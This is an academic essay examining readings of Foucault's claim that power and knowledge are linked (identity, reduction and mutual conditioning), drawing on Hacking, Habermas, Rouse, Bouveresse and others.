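Even an honest and careful examiner may find that people have changed since the last examination. Hacking calls this the "looping effect": experts classify people, the people respond by behaving or seeing themselves differently, and the experts then have to revise the classification. In his British Academy lecture *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) mentions his studies of this effect since 1983, including studies of child abuse, old criminology and the poverty line.

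Hacking's most striking case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose patients as having more than one personality. The early patients had two or three, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists came to treat having many personalities as a standard symptom, and therapists made bringing out more of them part of the treatment. They also taught that sexual abuse in early childhood was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and no longer expected patients to have several quite separate personalities, and patients stopped having them.

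Looping differs from gaming because the people actually change. Someone faking an illness knows that he is well, whereas a patient with seventeen personalities need not be pretending. In explaining what he means by "making up people", Hacking says it would be almost absurd to claim that nobody had high-functioning autism in 1950. But people could not think of themselves as high-functioning autists then, or deal with their families and employers as such, and by 2000 they could.

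This makes rising numbers hard for experts to interpret. The first large count of autistic children, in the London district of Camberwell, found 4.5 in every 10,000. American surveys that Reuters reported in 2006 found 57 in every 10,000. Hacking says that people still disagreed about whether more children had become autistic or doctors had widened the definition and grown more alert. Physicians who count broken legs have little or none of this problem.

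The connection between looping and power is less clear. Hacking's list of institutions that supported multiple personality includes clinics, training weekends, and the television talk shows of Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera. Nobody forced viewers to take up the diagnosis. Under Foucault's broad 1982 definition, a talk-show host may still exercise power over an audience, but this is very different from a doctor's power to decide who keeps a hospital bed. Authority mattered more in the consulting room. Hacking describes a doctor in Ontario who asked multiple personality patients for their health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph on it, and told them, "This is the person I am treating, nobody else." Hacking thinks a patient who accepted this would very probably become a different kind of person from one whose doctor believed in the diagnosis.

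Hacking also gives the people under study a more active role than Foucault does. In Foucault's chapter on the examination, they mostly submit, supervise one another or cheat. Hacking lists resistance as one of ten "engines" that make up people, along with counting, creating norms and normalizing. His best-known example is the gay movement, which took back a classification that psychiatrists had controlled since the late nineteenth century. The movement kept the category but changed who could speak for the people in it, so knowledge that began as a means of control later helped people resist that control.

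Looping might also explain why the thesis suits some sciences better than others. Electrons do not behave differently because physicists call them electrons. Bacteria do change when treated with antibiotics, but they are responding to the drug and would do so whatever they were called. Hacking confines his argument to the human sciences, which for him include much of clinical medicine. But looping does not affect every fact about people. A man's blood group stays the same when he learns what it is, though his behavior may change.

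### Inquiry and examination

Near the end of "Panopticism", Foucault himself distinguishes the natural sciences from the human sciences by their origins. He again traces the natural sciences to the medieval inquiry, which the English edition calls "investigation". He says that church courts and then lay courts adopted it in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries in place of oaths, ordeals and duels. He proposes the Inquisition as the model for how natural scientists establish facts. He says the human sciences came out of the examination in much the same way.

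The inquiry broke away from the courts, as Foucault had already conceded in 1972, but the examination "has remained extremely close to the disciplinary power that shaped it". A botanist who describes a fern may owe her habits of careful questioning to medieval judges, but her work no longer has anything to do with a court. When a school psychologist tests a child, however, the school may use the score to decide which class the child joins.

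Foucault considers the possibility that psychology has softened discipline rather than served it. Educational psychologists are meant to correct the harshness of schools, and medical and psychiatric interviews to correct the harshness of work. He answers that these experts merely send people from one authority to another. This dismisses them too quickly. Suppose a psychologist discovers that a boy whose teachers call him lazy is deaf. She sends him to a doctor, another authority, but she has also corrected the teachers' mistake, and he will probably have an easier time at school. Her examination stays close to power, but that does not make it a worse source of knowledge.

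Foucault's history of the natural sciences is also less secure than his contrast requires. He hedges it with "perhaps", "no doubt" and "to some extent", and he gives no example of a scientist who borrowed a method from a court, apart from calling Bacon a lawyer and statesman. Babylonian astronomers were recording the movements of the planets well over a thousand years before the Inquisition, so they could not have learned to keep records from medieval judges. Their science was not free from power, though, because they worked for kings who wanted omens.

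The examination may be able to break away from its origins, as the inquiry did. Foucault raises the possibility himself when he asks who will do for the human sciences what Bacon tried to do for the natural ones, though he adds, "Unless, of course, such a thing is not possible." Anonymous surveys are at least a partial answer. When researchers ask ten thousand people how much they drink and keep no names, they get their averages without a file on anyone, and no doctor or employer can use the answers against the person who gave them. But the averages may return as norms, and a doctor may then tell a patient that he drinks too much. Because anonymity doesn't remove the pressure of the norm, it gives researchers some detachment, but less than the botanist has.

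### Physics, medicine and psychiatry

In *Truth and Power* (1977), an interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino, Foucault explains why he started with psychiatry. When he was a student in the early 1950s, one of the great questions was the political status of science. The Lysenko affair, in which the Soviet government backed an agronomist who rejected genetics, was part of the background. Foucault says that asking how theoretical physics or organic chemistry relates to politics and economics would have been "an excessively complicated question". Psychiatry seemed easier because it was a "dubious" science whose practice was plainly connected with institutions and the need to keep order. Medicine, which he studied next, had a more solid scientific structure but was also deeply involved in society.

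This remark is about how difficult the connection would be to show for physics. People sometimes take it as an admission that the thesis does not apply to physics, but starting with an easier case leaves the harder one open. The remark does count against anyone who treats the thesis as already proved for physics, because Foucault says he chose a different subject.

His later remarks in the interview favour a wider reach. He is interested less in the power that outsiders impose on science than in the "effects of power" that "circulate among scientific statements" and govern which statements scientists will accept as fit to test. His examples are biology and medicine as well as psychiatry and political economy. But in the sense he defined in 1982, only people exercise power. To fit that definition, the idea has to be about people, such as the professors who decide what students learn and the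 editors who decide what to print, and it then becomes the more modest claim that every science has gatekeepers.

Several commentators stress that Foucault was not hostile to natural science. *Foucault's naturalism* (D'Cruz, 2024) argues that he respected it, and that readers who suspect him of reducing knowledge to power have mistaken a historical and critical project for a general theory of how to judge knowledge. The historian Philipp Sarasin told the journal CJLPA much the same while discussing the Covid-19 pandemic, when some of Foucault's readers, including the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, interpreted public health measures as the state's attempt to control everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Foucault's history of clinical medicine contains much less social criticism than his history of madness, and suggests this is because medicine, unlike psychiatry, has a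 substantial core of objective truth.

All of this is good evidence about what Foucault wanted to criticise, but weaker evidence about which sciences the power-knowledge thesis covers. Someone can admire virologists, accept their findings about a virus and still think that their field depends on power relations and creates new ones. The narrower view, that the thesis holds only for the study of human beings, needs a separate argument.

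### Power in the laboratory

Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science at Wesleyan University, has argued for the wider view since his book *Knowledge and Power* (1987). He explains how he came to it in *An Interview with Joseph Rouse* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Rouse, 2025). Many of the philosophers he learned from used the idea of a social practice to separate the human world from nature, and the social sciences from the natural ones. Rouse found their accounts of practices helpful but rejected the separation, because physics research is also something people do together, with equipment, training and shared standards that they argue about. People in any practice depend on one another while wanting different things, and what each of them does affects what the others can do. Rouse, who treats power and knowledge as constantly changing relations, takes this to be power in Foucault's sense, which means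 it is present in laboratories as well as clinics.

Rouse's argument works as far as it goes, but Foucault's concept of power is so broad that the same argument would work equally well for an orchestra. The thesis was supposed to be about savoir, so Rouse also needs to show that these relations affect what physicists can study and what they count as a fact.

In *Give Me a Lab*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1999) describes a more promising kind of case, Louis Pasteur's laboratory in Paris in 1881. Journalists, physicians and hygienists followed week by week what was happening to a few colonies of microbes there. Because so many outside groups had become interested in the work, Latour thinks it is a mistake to draw a sharp line between the inside and outside of the laboratory. The point is stronger when such work is used elsewhere. A vaccine that protects sheep in an experiment will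 protect a farmer's flock only if somebody keeps it fresh, injects the right dose and remembers which animals have had it, so farmers and vets have to change how they work. A natural science can therefore give some people a new influence over what others do, which is half of what *no knowledge without power* requires.

Pasteur's laboratory still differs from the examination. On a hospital ward, the doctor learns about and controls the same person. Pasteur learned about microbes, but the people whose actions had to change were farmers. He could do what he liked to the microbes, but in Foucault's terms that was only a capacity rather than power, since microbes are not free subjects. So even if Rouse is right that power is present in both places, finding out about something and governing someone are nearly the same act on the ward but not in the laboratory.

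To make the wider view convincing, its defenders need cases in which different power relations led natural scientists to different objects or categories, not just different budgets. The Cold War seems to offer little support, since Soviet and American chemists worked under very different governments but used the same periodic table. Rouse could reasonably answer that their laboratories were run in similar ways and that a fair comparison would need laboratories that differed more, but someone would still have to find such laboratories. The Lysenko affair doesn't help him either. The Soviet government suppressed genetics for years but could not make a lasting science out of what it put in its place, so the episode fits the old view of power as an obstacle to knowledge.

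Defenders of the narrower view have a different problem, because they must explain what is special about studying people. Human subject matter is not enough. A psychologist who asks volunteers which of two lines looks longer is studying people, but she gains no power over them, and they leave after half an hour. Looping is not enough either, since blood groups do not loop and a hospital can use a blood test to decide what happens to a patient.

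A better test is whether the experts, or the people who employ them, have authority over the people they study. This includes psychiatry, criminology, the testing of schoolchildren and much of medicine, and excludes the experiment with the lines and nearly all of chemistry. It also means that whether the thesis applies to a field depends on institutions, so it can come to apply even if the field's subject stays the same. For example, the Czech anatomist Jan Purkyně sorted fingerprints into nine patterns in 1823, and for decades this mattered to hardly anyone, but by the early twentieth century police forces were keeping fingerprints on file.

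## Reading the claim as identity

In the history of fingerprints, the knowledge came decades before the power, which suggests that the two are distinct. Many readers still favour the identity reading of Foucault's thesis, and the best-known objection, that the thesis refutes itself, depends on that reading.

### Strict identity and reduction

On the *strict identity* reading, "power" and "knowledge" are two names for a single thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" are two names for Venus. Whatever is true of one must then be true of the other, so nobody could gain power without gaining knowledge. *Reduction* is less extreme. A reductionist can admit that a prison governor's keys are not a piece of knowledge, but thinks that power settles what counts as true, and that being true is nothing more than counting as true. On this view, the governor's reports can't be wrong as long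 as he and his superiors have enough power to make everyone accept them.

Hardly anyone explicitly says that Foucault treats knowledge and power as strictly identical, though the philosopher Barry Allen may come closest. In *Knowledge And Civilization*, Allen (2004) rejects theories that confine knowledge to language or discourse, and he titles his chapter on Foucault "Stuck in the Order of Discourse". An abstract that appears to belong to this chapter describes knowledge and social power, as Foucault sees them, as "facets of each other". According to the abstract, Foucault's idea of knowledge is at fault, because if knowledge simply means the statements that institutions take seriously, anyone who looks for a connection between knowledge and power is bound to find one. That is a fair warning about savoir, but the abstract also credits Foucault with discovering a "reciprocity" between knowledge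 and power, which implies that they are two things rather than one.

Most critics have reduction in mind. Habermas (1986), in *The Genealogical Writing of History*, writes that in Foucault's work "validity claims are functionally reduced to effects of power". A validity claim, in his sense, is a speaker's claim that what they assert is true or right. His example is the end of gladiatorial games in the late Roman Empire. A historian might explain it by the humane influence of Christianity. On the account Habermas attributes to Foucault, rulers had stopped treating the people as a flock of sheep and begun to treat them as children who needed an education. The moral arguments against the games, on this account, only expressed the new way of ruling, and their merit plays no part in the explanation.

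Other critics say something similar. Wolf, who defends Foucault in *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, quotes Taylor as saying that for Foucault each system of power "defines its own variant of truth". He also quotes the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who thinks Foucault believes that truth is "relative to its sanctions". Strictly, these remarks accuse Foucault of relativism, the view that what is true varies from one society to another. A relativist need not give power any special role, and could think, for example, that truth depends on language. *The architectonic of Foucault's critique* (Lorenzini and Tiisala, 2023) mentions both charges together, and names Taylor, the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse and the British philosopher Miranda Fricker among those who make them.

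### The wording that invites it

Several of Foucault's own statements lend themselves to this reading. In *The Order of Discourse*, his 1970 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, he says that "discourse is the power which is to be seized". In an essay on Nietzsche that Habermas quotes, he writes that historical analysis reveals that "all knowledge rests upon injustice". At the end of the interview "Truth and Power", which English readers usually find in the collection *Power/Knowledge*, he dismisses the hope of freeing truth from every system of power, because "truth is already power".

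The line about injustice is the weakest evidence of the three. It comes from an exposition of Nietzsche, where it is hard to separate Foucault's opinions from Nietzsche's. Habermas himself says Foucault gives in to irrationalism only when interpreting Nietzsche.

"Truth is already power" is harder to explain away. Foucault gave that answer in writing, so it wasn't a slip of the tongue. But he had just explained that by "truth" he meant the "ensemble of rules" by which people separate the true from the false and attach "specific effects of power" to the true, not the truths that people discover and accept. One such rule is that only a doctor may certify a death. It makes sense to say that such rules are already power, because they determine whose word others have to act on, even though they do not determine whether the patient is dead.

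The word "is" does not have to express identity. People who say that money is power mean that money gives its owner power, not that the two are identical, since a poor general still has power. Foucault also says that truth is "linked in a circular relation" with the systems of power that produce it, which would be an odd way to describe one thing. He offers these ideas as suggestions for others to test, and admits that they must seem "confused and uncertain". They do, and much of the confusion comes from his using "truth" for a set of procedures, which he could have simply called procedures.

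*The Order of Discourse* also contains some of the best evidence against reduction. Foucault says there that, for any single proposition within a field, the division between true and false is neither arbitrary nor something an institution can change. His example is Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with peas in the 1860s revealed how living things inherit traits. Biologists ignored Mendel for over thirty years. Foucault says that Mendel told the truth but was not "within the true" of the biology of his time, meaning that biologists had no place for Mendel's objects and methods. A reductionist could not say that Mendel told the truth, because if being true were only counting as true, his laws would have been false until about 1900, when other botanists took them up.

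### The self-refutation argument

Critics who read Foucault as a reductionist argue that he undermines his own work. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Power settles which statements count as true.
2. There is nothing more to a statement's being true than its counting as true.
3. So power alone makes statements true.
4. Foucault's histories of madness, prisons and sex consist of statements that he presents as true.
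5. So if those statements are true, power alone makes them true.
6. The fact that power stands behind a statement is no reason to believe it.
7. So Foucault's histories give nobody a reason to believe them.

Habermas argues that if Foucault's view of power is valid, it must "destroy the foundation of validity" of the research it inspired. He adds that if the truth of Foucault's history amounted only to its effect on his followers, there would be no point in using it to expose the human sciences.

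Wolf calls this kind of mistake a performative contradiction: what someone says conflicts with the act of saying it, as when a man announces aloud that he cannot speak. The thesis does not contradict itself in the stricter sense of implying its own falsehood. A determined reductionist could accept the whole argument and say that Foucault's histories are true wherever his admirers dominate. Habermas considers a similar reply, that the histories are weapons in a struggle and do not need to be true. But then the histories could not show that psychiatrists had been wrong about anything. They could only help psychiatry's opponents win, and Habermas, borrowing Fraser's question, asks why anyone should join the struggle.

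The argument needs premise 2, that being true is nothing more than counting as true. Without it, premise 1 is only a claim about what people accept, and nothing follows about whether Foucault's histories are true. Premise 2 is what the reduction reading adds to the ordinary observation that powerful people influence what others believe. Strict identity would also undermine the histories, but in a different way, because if knowledge *is* power, then saying that Foucault knows something about prisons only means that he has power.

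Bouveresse thinks Foucault came to accept something like premise 2 because the phrase "production of truth" is ambiguous, according to *Jacques Bouveresse. Nietzsche contre Foucault*, a review of his 2016 book. To produce a truth can mean to reveal something that was already true, as a lawyer produces a document in court, or to create it, as a factory produces a car. Social conditions help produce theories in both senses, but Bouveresse argues that they create only what people *hold* to be true, and that Foucault confuses this with what *is* true.

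The distinction is sound, and many people who cite Foucault ignore it. It is less clear that Foucault ignores it, since he draws it himself in the case of Mendel, and in "Truth and Power" he says which sense of "truth" he means. But Bouveresse can fairly object that a writer who uses "truth" for what a society treats as true shouldn't expect readers to remember that meaning.

### What is left of the objection

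Suppose Foucault rejects premise 2. Power may still have affected how people received his books. He had a chair at the Collège de France, a leading publisher and an audience ready to hear criticism of prisons. But readers can check what he says. Anyone who doubts his account of school dormitories can look up the regulations of 1809. Historians have checked some of his other claims and, as Hacking reported, found mistakes.

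The thesis still raises a worry about trust. Someone who learns that he believes something only because his employer rewards people for believing it has a reason to look at the evidence again. If every field of knowledge presupposes power relations, Foucault's readers have the same reason to re-examine the evidence for his own claims. How much this should trouble them depends on whether the power relation made people ignore evidence. A torturer who wants a confession will get one whether or not the prisoner is guilty, but a university that pays a historian may not care what she finds. Foucault's general thesis is equally true of both cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to trust the confession or the historian's findings.

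Two more of Habermas's complaints look different once premise 2 is dropped. One is "presentism", by which he means that Foucault sees every past period through the problems of his own. Foucault agrees that he starts from the present. In "The Concern for Truth", a 1984 interview in the same volume as the Raulet interview discussed below, he says that genealogy begins with "a question posed in the present". This is a problem only if the question determines the answer. A doctor may study the history of cholera because her neighbours are dying of it, and still learn something about 1832 that she did not expect.

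Habermas's other complaint concerns Foucault's wish for historians to use the despised knowledge of people such as mental patients and nurses, or delinquents and wardens. Habermas compares this with the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's view that workers could see society more truly than their employers because of their place in production. Lukács could say this because he believed that the workers' interest was everyone's. Foucault had no such belief, so Habermas thinks he has no grounds for preferring the patients' knowledge to the doctors'. If the patients won, in Habermas's view, they would only set up a new hierarchy of knowledge.

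Habermas would be right if truth were merely an effect of power. But if it is something more, there is an ordinary reason to listen to patients: they were there. A man who spent ten years in an asylum knows what the attendants did at night, and the director may not. Like any other witness, he can also be mistaken or lie. Foucault can't treat the mere presence of power as a reason to disbelieve psychiatrists, because by his own account it is present in his work as well. He needs to show what power did to psychiatry in particular.

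### "I would not have to study them"

Foucault openly rejected the identity reading near the end of his life. In 1983 the philosopher Gérard Raulet asked him about the widespread view that reason is power and that we should therefore get rid of both. Foucault replied, in *Critical Theory/Intellectual History*, that nobody had said this. When Raulet insisted that people had, Foucault conceded but said that he begins to laugh when he reads "Knowledge is power" or "Power is knowledge" attributed to him. His problem was how the two are related. "If they were identical, I would not have to study them", he said, and he would have saved himself a lot of fatigue.

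As an argument, this is not quite good enough. Astronomers had to study the morning star and the evening star to find out that they were the same planet, so two things can turn out to be identical after years of work on how they are related. It is good evidence, however, of what Foucault thought he was doing. He did not set out from the assumption that power and knowledge are the same, and he did not believe that he had discovered it. (He also told Raulet that the links he had found were close but followed no general law.)

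Foucault gives a better argument in "The Concern for Truth". His former assistant François Ewald had suggested that his last books, on Greek and Roman ethics, marked a change in his thinking. Foucault replies that the public knows him as "the guy who said that knowledge merged with power", and that knowledge was only a thin mask over structures of domination. He calls this "so absurd as to be laughable". He had tried to show that similar forms of power could give rise to very different bodies of knowledge. The organisation of the hospital made it possible to confine the mad, and with that came a psychiatry whose structure "may leave one fairly skeptical". It also made it possible to study diseased organs after death, which became the foundation of a medicine with much better scientific prospects.

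If Foucault is right about the two hospitals, power and knowledge are not strictly identical. If they were, one could not vary without the other, but here much the same kind of power went with one dubious science and one promising one. The example is also evidence against reduction, though weaker. If power determined what was true, it would be hard to explain why pathologists made so much more progress than psychiatrists when the institutions behind them were so alike. A reductionist could answer that the institutions were less alike than Foucault says, and his phrase "fairly closely related" allows for some difference.

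Foucault rejects both the idea that knowledge and power merge and the idea that knowledge masks power. These ideas differ because a mask is distinct from what it hides. The French philosopher Philippe Sabot describes the mask idea as an "ideological" interpretation, on which every claim to true knowledge hides a will to dominate, and hides it more effectively because people think of truth as neutral. Anyone who holds this view must believe that someone can see behind the mask and accurately report what is there, so the view does not make all truth an effect of power. It resembles the Marxist account of ideology that Foucault had argued against in March 1973. He thought the trouble with the psychiatric file was what doctors could do with it, even when everything in it was correct.

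### A politics of truth

Lorenzini and Tiisala add an argument based on one of Foucault's favourite phrases, "the politics of truth". They say that if truth were simply power, the phrase would "lose its point", because nothing would distinguish truth from the other ways power works. The phrase is useful only if we can tell truth and power apart and each is somewhat independent of the other.

This argument works against strict identity, which turns "the politics of truth" into "the politics of power", but it works less well against reduction. Banknotes have value only because people accept them, and governments strongly influence that acceptance, yet the phrase "the politics of money" still has a point. A reductionist could likewise study truth as something that societies make and that has its own institutions and rules.

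Lorenzini and Tiisala have stronger evidence in Foucault's 1978 lecture "What Is Critique?", where he says that to criticise is to claim the right to question truth about its effects of power and to question power about its discourses of truth. A patient who asks what a diagnosis will allow the hospital to do to him is questioning truth about its effects of power. If he asks whether the hospital's reasons for keeping him are true, he is questioning power about its discourse of truth. On the reduction reading, the second question would be pointless if the hospital were powerful enough, since whatever it said would be true.

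The same goes for *parrhesia*, the ancient Greek practice of speaking the truth when it is dangerous, which Foucault studied in his last years. A courtier who tells a tyrant that he is ruining the city is contradicting the person in power. If power determined what was true, the courtier would be brave but wrong. Foucault could speak plainly in this way himself. When General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland in December 1981, the French foreign minister said that it concerned only the Poles. Foucault later brought this up with Ewald and asked, "was this true?" He plainly did not think that the minister's position made the statement true.

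Many readers have taken Foucault for a reductionist, and Lorenzini and Tiisala put part of the blame on some of his friends. They distinguish the reductionist reading from an *eliminativist* one, according to which Foucault wanted to remove the concern for truth from ethics and politics. They find the eliminativist reading in Hacking, Harcourt and the American philosopher Arnold Davidson. Hacking, for example, credits Foucault with suggesting that we should separate how we live from what we know, because people who lecture us about the good life usually claim to know the truth about desire or vitamins, and "there are no such truths to know".

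An eliminativist can believe that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, whoever is in power. He doubts only that we can learn how to live from such facts, so the self-refutation argument does not work against him. But if Foucault's admirers say that he had no use for truth in criticism, his opponents will naturally conclude that he thought there was no truth. Lorenzini and Tiisala also reject the eliminativist reading, because it makes Foucault's interest in parrhesia hard to explain. In his later book *The Force of Truth*, Lorenzini argues that Foucault never questioned truth itself, but asked how some true or supposedly true claims gain the force to govern what we do while others do not.

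### Whether his denial settles it

An author's denial does not always settle what he is committed to. If a lease forbids "all animals", the landlord cannot settle whether it covers goldfish by saying afterwards that he never thought about them. Likewise, if the identity of power and knowledge followed from what Foucault wrote in 1975, his laughter in 1983 would show only that he hadn't noticed or had changed his mind.

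Foucault wrote that power and knowledge "directly imply one another", but this does not make them identical. A magnet's north and south poles cannot exist without each other, yet they are at opposite ends. Foucault had already drawn the distinction in his lecture of March 1973, before people criticised him. Habermas and Taylor could hardly have known this, because the lecture did not appear in print until 2013. They had to rely on the books and interviews, in which the warnings are much less prominent than the slogans.

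Bouveresse tries to avoid the force of the denial. A review of his last book in La Vie des idées (2022) quotes him as saying that he is concerned with what Foucault largely succeeded in making people believe, not with what Foucault himself believed. The reviewer replies that Bouveresse never properly asks when an author is responsible for his followers' distortions. An author's responsibility seems to depend partly on how carelessly he wrote and whether he corrected the distortions when he saw them.

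Foucault blamed the misreading on journalism, which he thought reduced ideas to slogans. He told Raulet that it had taken fifteen years for his book on madness to be reduced to the slogan that the eighteenth century locked up everyone who was mad, but only three weeks for the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* to become "Sexuality has never been repressed". Journalism can't be the whole explanation, because several of his critics knew his work very well. The philosopher Pascal Engel, who published a critical book on Foucault in 2024 and dedicated it to Bouveresse, had long been Foucault's "fervent disciple", according to Books & Ideas (2025). Foucault also thought that writers had an added responsibility because ideas now turned into slogans so quickly. By that standard he deserves some blame for "truth is already power", though he also deserves some credit for correcting the misreading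 in interviews.

Foucault is also not responsible for every view his critics attribute to him. *Habermas's Foucault under suspicion* argues that Habermas's criticisms apply only to Habermas's version of Foucault. This seems mostly right for the charge of reduction.

### The blackmailer's bluff

Whatever Foucault meant, a bluff is evidence that power and knowledge are not the same, because it can give someone power without the knowledge he claims to have. Suppose a man writes to a banker he has never met, "I know what you did in Lyon", and demands money. He has no idea whether the banker has ever been to Lyon, but the banker did do something there that he is ashamed of, and he pays. The banker could have ignored the letter or gone to the police, so this is a power relation in the sense that Foucault defined in 1982.

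A defender of strict identity could say that the blackmailer did know some useful things, for instance that bankers often have secrets and fear for their reputations. But he knew all this the day before he posted the letter, when he had no power over the banker. Only the power was new, so the two cannot be the same thing. It does not help to identify power with *savoir* instead of one man's *connaissance*. The letter worked because there were banks, newspapers and criminal courts, with their records and their ideas of what makes a man respectable, but all of these were there the day before as well. Nor can the defender say that the blackmailer had the power all along and had not used it, because Foucault thinks of power as something people exercise, not something they own.

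Reduction runs into a different difficulty. The letter made the banker accept that the blackmailer knew about Lyon. If truth were only what power gets people to accept, the blackmailer would have known about Lyon, and the letter would not have been a bluff. A reductionist will probably answer that one frightened banker does not decide what counts as true, and that a court could establish that the blackmailer knew nothing. But the court would do this by asking him what happened in Lyon and finding that he couldn't say. If both men die before anyone asks, no court will ever rule, and the blackmailer will still have known nothing about Lyon.

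## Reading the claim as mutual conditioning

On the mutual-conditioning reading, power and knowledge are distinct, but each is a condition of the other. The blackmailer's power, for example, was distinct from the criminal records but depended on them, because they helped to make his letter frightening. The police could compile those records only because they had the authority to question people.

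### Causal and constitutive conditions

*Causal conditioning* takes time. Suppose a clinic treats fevers for ten years and counts how many patients recover. A minister is impressed by the figures and gives the clinic the right to license other doctors, and the clinic then has more patients to count. Each step follows the one before, and any of them could have failed to happen. The minister might have ignored the figures, for example.

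In *constitutive conditioning*, one thing is part of what makes another what it is. For example, the rules of chess define checkmate, so there is no checkmate without them. This differs from the way a push causes a fall.

Foucault's "delinquent" is a case of this kind. *Discipline and Punish* distinguishes the offender, whom a court convicts for a particular act, from the delinquent, whose childhood, habits and character the prison studies. People stole long before prisons kept files, but nobody was a delinquent in this sense until officials recorded prisoners' life histories, and officials would have had no reason to do so without the idea that a convict is a type of person.

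The file and the category both belong to savoir, so the example involves power only once a warden watches a man more closely because his file describes him as incorrigible. The warden could have locked him up without that category, but he could not have treated him *as* an incorrigible delinquent.

*Foucault's Strata and Fields* (Kusch, 1991) uses the head of a university department to illustrate a similar idea from the sociologist Barry Barnes. The head has authority partly because his colleagues believe he has it, so their belief helps to make itself true. Barnes concludes that knowledge and social power are one thing seen in two ways. This does not follow, because everyone in the department knows who the head is, but only the head can refuse a request for leave. Barnes replies that the colleagues have power too, and that the head merely has discretion over how it is used. Kusch objects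 that this leaves out power over other people, which the argument was supposed to explain.

Kusch's own view is that the relation between scientific knowledge and social power is "internal-essential", meaning that scientific knowledge would not be what it is without social power. If the relation were only accidental, it could disappear and leave both as they were. He illustrates the contrast with a man who is the same person after a friend bullies him into a second beer, but who might have become someone else with other parents and teachers. Kusch adds that the relation is at least partly causal, and he cites Foucault's 1983 denial that power and knowledge are identical.

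Foucault does not say which kind of conditioning he has in mind. In *The History of Sexuality*, he asks how local power relations made certain ways of talking about sex possible, and how people then used this talk to support power relations. Supporting power relations is causal, but making a way of talking possible may or may not be.

### Four rules and the body of a child

Foucault follows this question with four rules of method, on pages 98 to 102 of the English translation. He calls them "cautionary prescriptions" rather than imperatives. One of his examples is the body of the child. European doctors and teachers began campaigning against masturbation by children in the eighteenth century, and Foucault says the campaign lasted nearly two hundred years.

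Under Foucault's *rule of immanence*, sexuality became a subject of investigation "only because relations of power had established it as a possible object". Historians should not imagine that it was always there for disinterested scientists to study, had power not interfered. Sexuality could, in turn, become a target of power because people already had techniques for finding out about it and talking about it. Foucault calls the places where this happens "local centers" of power-knowledge. One was the child in its cradle or bed, surrounded by a "watch-crew" of parents, nurses, servants, teachers and doctors. A doctor's warnings could give parents a reason to watch, and what the parents noticed could give the doctor something to write about.

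Foucault also says under this rule that between techniques of knowledge and strategies of power "there is no exteriority", but he adds in the same sentence that they have "specific roles" and are "linked together on the basis of their difference". The full sentence is probably his clearest short statement of mutual conditioning, though without the second half it sounds like the identity reading. A sale similarly needs both a buyer and a seller, who do different things. In the nursery, a nurse who writes down that a child slept badly is gathering information, while a nurse who ties the child's hands is acting on the child.

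Under Foucault's *rule of continual variations*, historians should not draw up a fixed list of who has power and who is kept ignorant. He writes that relations of power-knowledge are "matrices of transformations". For example, doctors at first advised parents about the child's sexuality, and the parents acted as their assistants. Eventually psychiatrists dealt with the child directly and began to investigate the parents' sexuality as well.

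The name of Foucault's *rule of double conditioning* suggests the power-knowledge thesis, but the rule is about tactics and strategies. A father's insistence that the nursery door stay open is a local tactic, while an effort to control a nation's birth rate is a strategy. Foucault says that strategies have wide effects only if they rest on many local relations, and that local relations keep working only if they eventually fit into some strategy. He doesn't think the father represents the king in the home. The family was useful to people who wanted to raise or lower the birth rate because it worked differently from the state. The rule of immanence is therefore the one to cite as textual evidence that power and knowledge condition each other.

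Finally, under the *rule of the tactical polyvalence of discourses*, the same statements can serve opposite purposes. Foucault writes that "it is in discourse that power and knowledge are joined together", so we should not sort what people say into the talk of the powerful and the talk of the powerless. The claim that children have sexual feelings could justify keeping the lamps lit in a dormitory, but it could also support a reformer who wanted adults to answer children's questions honestly.

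Historians can use the rules to decide where to look, but not as evidence of what they will find. The example of the child also doesn't justify the phrase "only because" in the rule of immanence. Doctors might have become curious about children's sexuality without any campaign, as they did about measles. And much of what the campaign taught was false, since doctors blamed masturbation for consumption and madness. So the example shows at most that power relations helped form a savoir, not that they helped anyone discover the truth about children.

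### Reverse discourse

Foucault uses homosexuality as an example of how people turned knowledge against the power it had served. For centuries, he says, people hardly spoke of sodomy. This silence allowed extremely severe punishment, and courts still sentenced men to burn in the eighteenth century. But it also allowed tolerance, which the rarity of such sentences suggests was common. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists and lawyers ended the silence by describing types and subtypes of homosexual, which allowed much closer social control. Their descriptions also made possible what Foucault calls a "reverse" discourse, in which homosexual people began to demand acceptance as legitimate or natural, often in the medical vocabulary doctors had used to disqualify them. For example, if a doctor testifies that a man was born with his desires, a prosecutor can use the testimony to argue for confining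 him, while his own lawyer can use it to argue that the law is punishing him for his nature.

Reverse discourse shows that knowledge can be a condition of power without being a tool of the powerful. Foucault said in March 1973 that all knowledge enables the exercise of a power, but he did not specify whose power.

His order of events needs correcting, though. The German lawyer Karl Heinrich Ulrichs began publishing pamphlets in defence of men who loved men in 1864, several years before Westphal's article. The writer Karl Maria Kertbeny introduced the word "homosexual" in 1869, in a pamphlet against the Prussian law on sodomy, and psychiatrists adopted it later. Opponents of the law therefore helped create the category that Foucault says they took over from medicine. This still fits the mutual-conditioning reading, since Kertbeny would have had no reason to write the pamphlet without the law,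 but here power led to knowledge by provoking people to argue against the law.

Foucault himself tried to help produce knowledge of this sort. In January 1986 his friend, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, told students about the Prison Information Group, which Foucault had helped to found. Television programmes about prisons featured lawyers, judges and prison visitors, but never prisoners. The group wrote a questionnaire and gave it to wives and parents queuing at the prison gates, hoping the prisoners would answer and rewrite it.

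The group soon had power relations of its own. One former prisoner had prestige because he had joined first. When a second arrived, the two compared prison sentences, and the man who had done fifteen years in hard prisons distrusted the one who had done eight at Melun. Deleuze takes this as support for Foucault's claim that power relations are everywhere. It is weaker support for *no knowledge without power*, because the answers to the questionnaire might have been the same if the two men had got on well.

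### Alcoff, Rouse and Deleuze

Philosophers who accept that power and knowledge condition each other still disagree about how the two are related. In *Foucault's normative epistemology*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that Foucault consistently treats them as a dyad, without reducing knowledge to power. In her view, knowledge therefore needs its own analysis, "irreducible to the strategic maneuvers of power".

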